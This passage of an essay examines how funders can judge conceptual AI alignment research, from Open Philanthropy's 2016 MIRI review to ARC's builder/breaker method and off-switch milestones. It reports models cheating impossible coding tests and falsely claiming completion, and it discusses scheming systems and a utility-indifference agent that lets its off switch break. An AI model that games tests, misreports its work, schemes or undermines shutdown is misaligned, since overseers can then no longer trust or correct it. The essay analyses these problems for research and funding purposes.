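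Two of the foundation's four technical advisers, Paul Christiano, Jacob Steinhardt, Christopher Olah and Dario Amodei, reviewed each paper. Seven computer science professors and a graduate student provided outside reviews. Daniel Dewey, a programme officer, spent about 100 hours trying to understand MIRI's research agenda, and staff and advisers then met for a whole day.

The foundation divided the questions sensibly. It asked the outsiders whether the arguments were sound, new and difficult, and what they added to the theory of reasoning with limited computing power. It asked its own advisers whether any of this would make AI safer. Open Philanthropy's *Anonymized Reviews of Three Recent Papers from MIRI’s Agent Foundations Research Agenda* (2016) covers three papers:

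- The first paper describes software that lets a theorem prover reason about its own proofs. An AI system that rewrites its own code might need something like this to check that the new version is safe.
- The second assigns probabilities to mathematical statements that nobody has settled, such as whether a very distant digit of π is 7.
- The third is about predicting the results of computations when the answers arrive after longer and longer delays.

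| Paper | Does the argument hold? | How hard was it to produce? | Does it matter for AI safety? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning about one's own proofs | Working prototype, no serious fault found | About 20 people in the world could have started on it | One adviser said "fairly typical", the other "less promising than usual" |
| Probabilities for mathematics | The theorems seem correct | No estimate | Between "no special claim to relevance" and "less promising than usual" |
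| Predictions with delays | Gaps in the main proof | A day or two for a good graduate student, or a couple of weeks for an expert | The same range |

Reviewers could settle the questions in the first column. One reviewer of the delays paper pointed out that its proof treated a random quantity as fixed. Nate Soares, then MIRI's executive director, conceded in *Comments on the Open Philanthropy Project's Anonymized Reviews* (2016) that the proof was "a bit lax", and a colleague published clarifications.

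The same reviewer asked why the paper hadn't used a simple standard method that gives more weight to forecasters who have done well so far. Soares replied that the paper included an example designed to make that method fail. In the example, the method counts a single coin flip many times, as if it were a long run of evidence, and assigns near certainty to a wrong answer. Anyone with the right training can work through the example and check whether he was right.

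The reviews agreed less on difficulty and offered no such way to settle relevance. Both advisers who reviewed the theorem-prover paper doubted that it addressed a real obstacle. One called it the most impressive MIRI work he or she knew of but expected real AI systems to reason mostly by rules of thumb. The other thought there was room for legitimate disagreement. An outside reviewer of the second paper called its significance "to a large extent a subjective question".

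Soares attributed most of the disagreement to his being more pessimistic than the advisers about aligning very capable AI without a principled understanding of how it reasons, and more hopeful that basic research could change which kind of AI was developed first. A review of five results couldn't settle either question.

### What the foundation concluded

Open Philanthropy concluded that MIRI had made relatively limited progress and that its agenda had little potential compared with other work the foundation might support. It called the second conclusion particularly tentative. Its advisers compared MIRI's total output to what an "intelligent but unsupervised graduate student" might produce in one to three years. They strongly agreed that the work was especially unlikely to help if deep learning led to transformative AI within 20 years.

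The foundation therefore decided against a grant of $1.5 million a year for two years and gave $500,000. It thought one could make a case for any annual figure from nothing to $1.5 million. Some of its reasons for giving the money didn't depend on the papers, including MIRI's early work explaining the alignment problem and the time its staff had spent on the review. The foundation also wasn't sure of its assessment. Christiano had thought about these topics for longer than the other advisers and tended to be the most optimistic about MIRI. He may have understood the work better, or people who spend years on a question may come to think it more important.

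MIRI had warned in advance that, whether or not it had made real progress, reviewers probably wouldn't be impressed without much more discussion than they had time for. If that was true, the reviews contained little information. If reviewers are unimpressed by 80% of good work and 80% of bad work, a funder can't use their lack of enthusiasm to tell the two apart. But a group doing poor work could give the same warning, and the foundation saw no better way to find out whether MIRI had made progress.

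Soares also put numbers on his expectations. He expected mostly lukewarm reviews, which was about right. But he gave only a 10% chance that outside reviewers would rate the theorem-prover paper "good", and its one outside reviewer called the results "an important milestone". He also said he would be quite surprised if anyone found errors other than typos in the delays paper. Forecasts like these are useful when research has no score because a funder can check them, but they measure how well a grantee understands its reviewers rather than how valuable its research is.

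### Why the second grant was larger

A year later, the foundation gave MIRI $3.75 million over three years, or $1.25 million a year. Open Philanthropy's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute General Support 2017* (2017) gives two main reasons for the increase. A machine learning researcher with an outstanding reputation and an interest in AI safety had written a very positive review of MIRI's work on logical induction, the result that MIRI hadn't yet written up in 2016. The foundation had also made more AI safety grants by then, so it worried less that a large one would look like a strong endorsement of MIRI's approach.

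The foundation was still sceptical, given the balance of its advisers' opinions, but it now had a much stronger case that the research had a nontrivial chance of proving extremely valuable. Another grant, listed by the foundation Good Ventures, gave MIRI $2,652,500 over two years, slightly more per year than the other grant.

One review therefore helped to raise MIRI's annual funding to two and a half times its previous level. The review was about a newer result, which MIRI also considered its best, so the foundation wasn't just repeating a question until it got a different answer. Still, a funder who consults enough people risks finding support for work that isn't valuable. If 12 good researchers each have an independent 10% chance of being enthusiastic about such work, there is a 72% chance that at least one will be (1 − 0.9¹²). The foundation reduced this risk by setting high standards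 for the reviewer and also counting the other opinions.

I think the MIRI review shows that experts can catch bad arguments in conceptual work and explain why they disagree about its value. It doesn't show that they judged that value correctly, and no later event has settled the question. The advisers thought this research would probably be less useful if deep learning became the dominant approach, which it did, but MIRI would say that people still lack a principled understanding of how such systems reason.

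The review form also required reviewers to estimate how hard it would be for someone else to get the same results, which may have been the wrong question. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a senior researcher at MIRI, argued before the review that the most useful safety ideas would have very simple cores, and that reviewers who hadn't struggled with the problem would think they could have had those ideas themselves. If he is right, difficulty is a poor guide to value. But trivial ideas look simple too, so reviewers still have to work out which simple ideas are important.

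### Looking for a case that breaks the proposal

Christiano's Alignment Research Center has tried to make conceptual work easier to check. In its method, a "builder" proposes an algorithm for training an AI system, and a "breaker" describes a case in which the algorithm would produce a dangerous system. The builder then changes the algorithm, and they repeat this until the breaker runs out of plausible cases or they decide that the approach can't work.

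The centre used this method to work on eliciting latent knowledge, the problem that Wentworth's Alice gave up on. In one example, an AI system guards a diamond in a vault, and its owners want to train it to say truthfully whether the diamond is still there.

1. The builder suggests training the system on questions whose answers people already know.
2. The breaker replies that the system might learn to report what a person watching the cameras would believe. That answer is correct in every training example, but it is wrong once a thief puts a picture of the diamond in front of the camera.
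3. The builder suggests giving the human judges better tools, so that they can label harder examples.
4. The breaker imagines a system that models those better-equipped judges too, and a theft that even they would miss.

Neither of them has to build anything. The breaker's case doesn't have to be likely, only consistent with what people know about how AI systems learn.

When researchers propose algorithms and look for cases that break them, others can verify part of the judgement about their progress. People who disagree about the value of the whole agenda may still accept that a particular case breaks a particular proposal. A funder can also read the record of proposals and failures, which is more informative than a count of papers. A long record isn't necessarily a good one, though, because a team can lengthen it by proposing algorithms that are easy to break.

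The method is better at rejecting proposals than at confirming them. Suppose 10% of proposals are sound, and a critic who spends a month on a flawed one has a 50% chance of breaking it. If a proposal survives three critics who think independently, the chance that it is sound rises to 47%. If all three have the same blind spots, the second and third add nothing, and the chance rises only to 18%. A funder who pays for critics should therefore choose people who disagree with one another.

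People also have to judge whether a case is plausible. A breaker with enough imagination can reject every proposal, and a builder can dismiss any inconvenient case as far-fetched.

### Carlsmith's middle category

So far the dispute has mostly set scorable work against conceptual work. Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who writes about AI risk, adds a category between them in *Can We Safely Automate Alignment Research?* (2025). He distinguishes three kinds of research by how people evaluate it:

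- In "number-go-up" tasks, progress shows in a metric.
- In normal science, people run experiments and argue about what the results mean. This is harder to evaluate than a metric, but humanity has a fairly good record of doing so.
- In conceptual research, evaluation comes down mostly to people thinking about the work, which he considers a weak method by comparison.

Carlsmith thinks a lot of alignment research is normal science. Funders can check such research without setting a yearly numerical target. A team studying how training generalises can say in advance what it will test and report honestly what it found, and other scientists can repeat the experiments. Funders who divide all safety research into work that can be scored and work that is exempt from checks may put these teams in a category that doesn't fit them.

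He also distinguishes between evaluating research and evaluating the process that produced it. You may not be able to check the equations in a string theory textbook, but it helps to know that good physicists wrote it. Similarly, a funder can put some trust in a conceptual researcher whose earlier work was sound and who admitted when she was stuck. This is much of the argument for funding people instead of projects.

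Carlsmith doesn't treat direct human evaluation as sufficient. People already disagree about which existing alignment research is good, even though it comes from colleagues who are trying to be honest. They may be worse at judging work by an AI system whose habits they understand less.

### Fuzzy tasks

When experts disagree, a funder at least knows that something may be wrong. Errors that all the experts share are worse, because nobody objects to them. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) argue in *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* that alignment research contains many tasks where such shared errors are likely. They contrast crisp tasks, such as proving a theorem, with fuzzy tasks like those that gave Leike's team trouble. They worry most about fuzzy tasks on which human judgement is systematically flawed.

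Nobody can safely put a superintelligent system in charge of something dangerous to see whether it misbehaves, so researchers have to measure substitutes, such as honesty in a test, and then judge how much they can infer from these about the real danger. They also have to combine many results into one assessment of whether a system is safe, even though the results may share a mistake.

Bowkis and colleagues illustrate the second problem with ten papers that all rest on one assumption about how AI systems behave. To use invented numbers, suppose a developer initially thinks there is a 50% chance that a new system is scheming, meaning that it secretly pursues its own goals. If each paper independently halves the odds, ten papers reduce them to 1 to 1,024, a chance of about 0.1%. But if there is a 20% chance that the shared assumption is false and the papers therefore provide no evidence, the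 chance of scheming is about 10% (0.8 × 0.1% + 0.2 × 50%), roughly a hundred times higher, even if every paper reported its own experiment correctly.

Scientists have usually corrected errors of judgement by trying again. Bowkis and colleagues give the example of the aether, the medium that nineteenth-century physicists thought carried light. Physicists abandoned the idea after an experiment conflicted with it and a better theory emerged. This process works less well where hypotheses are hard to test, as in parts of psychology. In alignment, researchers could discover their error by releasing a dangerous system.

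A panel might agree on a bad idea for years, which is a reason to be wary of research exempt from milestones. But milestones also depend on judgement, because someone has to decide whether the measured substitute means anything. Bowkis and colleagues point out that even automated attack tests, which look clear-cut, involve many judgement calls about what to look for and how to interpret it. They also list steering research, including dividing resources between directions, among the fuzzy tasks that are hard to supervise. A funder who demands scores still has to do a fuzzy task when choosing what to score.

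Their evidence for systematic error is mostly historical. Their argument makes it plausible that alignment experts share mistakes, but they don't measure how often this happens.

### Does theory offer more ground truth?

Geoffrey Irving and Jacob Pfau, who worked on that paper, also helped found Resolution. In its announcement, Resolution claims that theoretical research has more sources of ground truth than "empirical metric climbing". This is mostly compatible with what Bowkis and colleagues say, though it sounds like the opposite.

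When a team tries to improve a metric, the metric is its main evidence of progress. A team that combines theory with experiments can also check its proofs, look for counterexamples and test its theory's predictions. Resolution describes this as having two different filters for false progress. If each filter independently let through 20% of false results, both together would let through 4%. Better filtering matters a great deal to an organisation that wants AI systems to do much of its research, because people can't read everything those systems write.

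Bowkis and colleagues would accept most of this, since they use proving a mathematical result as an example of a crisp task. The hard part is choosing what to prove. Resolution suggests that choosing good definitions may be the hardest part of mathematics, and acknowledges that errors of research taste can be very hard to catch. If the team's definition of safety is wrong, a proof and an experiment based on it can both succeed without the second filter catching the error.

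Resolution hopes to prove asymptotic guarantees, which are proofs that a training method becomes safe enough as quantities such as training time and data grow large. Reviewers complained in 2016 that MIRI's asymptotic results revealed little about a system that has to act after a limited amount of thinking, and Resolution's results could have the same problem. Resolution is more careful about this, since it doesn't expect to prove such guarantees for neural networks and plans experiments to bring real training closer to the conditions its theorems assume. Someone will still have to judge when real training is close enough to those conditions.

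Resolution's claim also compares theory with its weakest alternative. Normal science in Carlsmith's sense has more than one source of evidence too, because experimenters can repeat a result, change one cause at a time and test rival explanations. I would accept the claim if theory were compared with a team that only tries to raise a benchmark score, but it is much less clear if the comparison is with a good experimental group. Even where the claim holds, it is about finding errors within a line of research, so it doesn't help a funder decide whether to support debate between AI systems or the theory of correctability.

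### When AI systems do the research

In an August 2026 study by Chen Yueh-Han and colleagues at Anthropic, AI systems working as automated alignment researchers mitigated ten target failures. That fits Leike's expectation that automated researchers will do best where progress is measurable. It is harder to measure progress in working out which failures matter, or what would count as a real fix in a much more capable system.

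People draw two conclusions about funding from this kind of progress. The first, that philanthropic money is worth more elsewhere because scorable research is becoming cheap, doesn't follow from cheapness alone, since a funder may sensibly buy more of something when it becomes better value. In the earlier square-root model, a funder who rates both kinds of work equally splits the budget 50/50. If AI makes each pound of scorable work four times as productive, the weight on scorable work doubles and the best split becomes 80/20 in its favour.

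The conclusion depends on one of two further assumptions. The first is that AI companies will do the scorable work anyway, so a foundation's money adds little. ARIA gave roughly this reason for cancelling the machine-learning part of its programme. The second is that progress on the problem has a limit, as when a failure rate reaches zero and more money can't lower it. Both are plausible for widely used safety tests, but less so for a neglected test that no company has a reason to run.

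More worryingly, AI systems can also produce conceptual arguments, and may do so much faster than anyone can check them. Dewey spent about 100 hours on MIRI's agenda. If AI systems wrote 1,000 agendas a year, reviewing them all this carefully would take about 56 experts working 1,800 hours each, more than four times the 12 people counted at active theory groups in 2025. Reviewers could quickly reject many of the agendas for plain errors, but the persuasive ones would take the most time.

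Bowkis and colleagues expect the remaining errors to be hard to find. Developers train AI systems on human approval, so the mistakes that survive tend to be those that people overlook. The systems may also make mistakes that no human would, and copies of the same model are likely to make the same mistakes. The paper cites figures from impossible coding tasks, where Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time by default and GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have finished in 29% of samples. Newer models may do better, and people can still catch many of these errors fairly easily. A false claim about what a definition of correctability achieves would be harder to catch than a failed test.

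These two conclusions are compatible. If automated researchers make conceptual writing easy to produce too, a funder shouldn't move money from benchmarks to conceptual output in general. The scarce resources will be good questions and people who can judge the answers. Carlsmith is hopeful because automated experiments that are easy to run could test and improve evaluation methods, which could then help people judge the conceptual work.

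Bowkis and colleagues suggest starting with tasks that are easy for a specialist to judge but hard for other people, and seeing which methods help the others reach the specialist's answer. They also suggest using finished research projects that a model hasn't seen, where people already know what worked. A funder could test its own panel similarly by giving reviewers old proposals, perhaps from ten years ago, without telling them the outcomes. This may make it possible to score the judges even if nobody can score current conceptual research. The test would favour judges who are good at recognising ideas that other people have since accepted, so it might miss those with a rarer kind of insight.

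### One project's milestones, written three ways

Consider a team that wants to design an off switch that a capable AI system has no reason to interfere with. One approach, utility indifference, tries to make the system care equally about both outcomes. If a system expects 100 points from carrying on and 5 from shutting down, its designers add a bonus of 95 for shutting down:

> value of shutdown = 5 + (100 − 5) = 100 = value of carrying on

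The system then gains nothing by stopping people from pressing the switch, but it also gains nothing by keeping the switch working. If a repair would lower its score from 100 to 99, it lets the switch break.

In comments that Soares published, Yudkowsky used this problem to describe what progress looks like. Researchers first have to see that there is an open problem, then solve it for an idealised system with unlimited computing power, and much later find a version that works with real machine learning. Stuart Armstrong's early proposal failed completely, but Yudkowsky still counted it as progress because it gave others something specific to fix.

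A funder who wants a measured outcome might write:

> By month 12, an AI agent trained with the team's method shuts down on request in at least 99% of 1,000 simulated tasks. It also completes at least 90% of the tasks in which nobody asks it to stop.

The milestone is competent, but the team's best strategy for meeting it would be to train a present-day model to obey the request. That model might pass even if it couldn't plan around an off switch. The funder would get useful work on obedience but no answer to the original question.

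A milestone that relies on an argument others can verify might read:

> By month 12, the team has stated a formal condition for an agent that doesn't resist shutdown, doesn't seek it, and keeps its off switch working. The team has proved either that some idealised agent meets this condition or that none can. Two outside mathematicians have checked the proof.

This version is closer, and a negative result counts. It keeps the formal problem but leaves out the question of whether that problem is the right one. Suppose that in month 8 the team thinks of an agent that meets the condition and still hides the information that would make people want to press the switch. The condition is then wrong, and the team must either finish a proof about it anyway or miss the milestone.

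The last version relies on expert judgement:

> By month 12, the team has written an account of what it thinks a safe off switch requires, including each proposal it tried and the case where it failed. Three reviewers with different views each spend 100 hours on the account and can question the team. Each reports separately on whether a new team should now approach the problem differently, and why. The team predicts the reviewers' answers in advance.

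Only this version leaves the problem intact. The team can change its formal condition, abandon utility indifference or conclude that "off switch" was the wrong idea, and still have something to deliver. At $150 an hour, the reviews would cost $45,000, or 9% of a $500,000 grant.

This version also gives the funder the least certainty. The reviewers may share a blind spot or be swayed by good writing, so their reports are a poor basis for an automatic go/no-go rule. They are a better basis for a decision like Open Philanthropy's in 2016, when it gave part of the money and planned to look again. The funder can also ask an outside mathematician to check whether any proof or counterexample in the account is correct, though the reviewers would still have to judge whether it matters.
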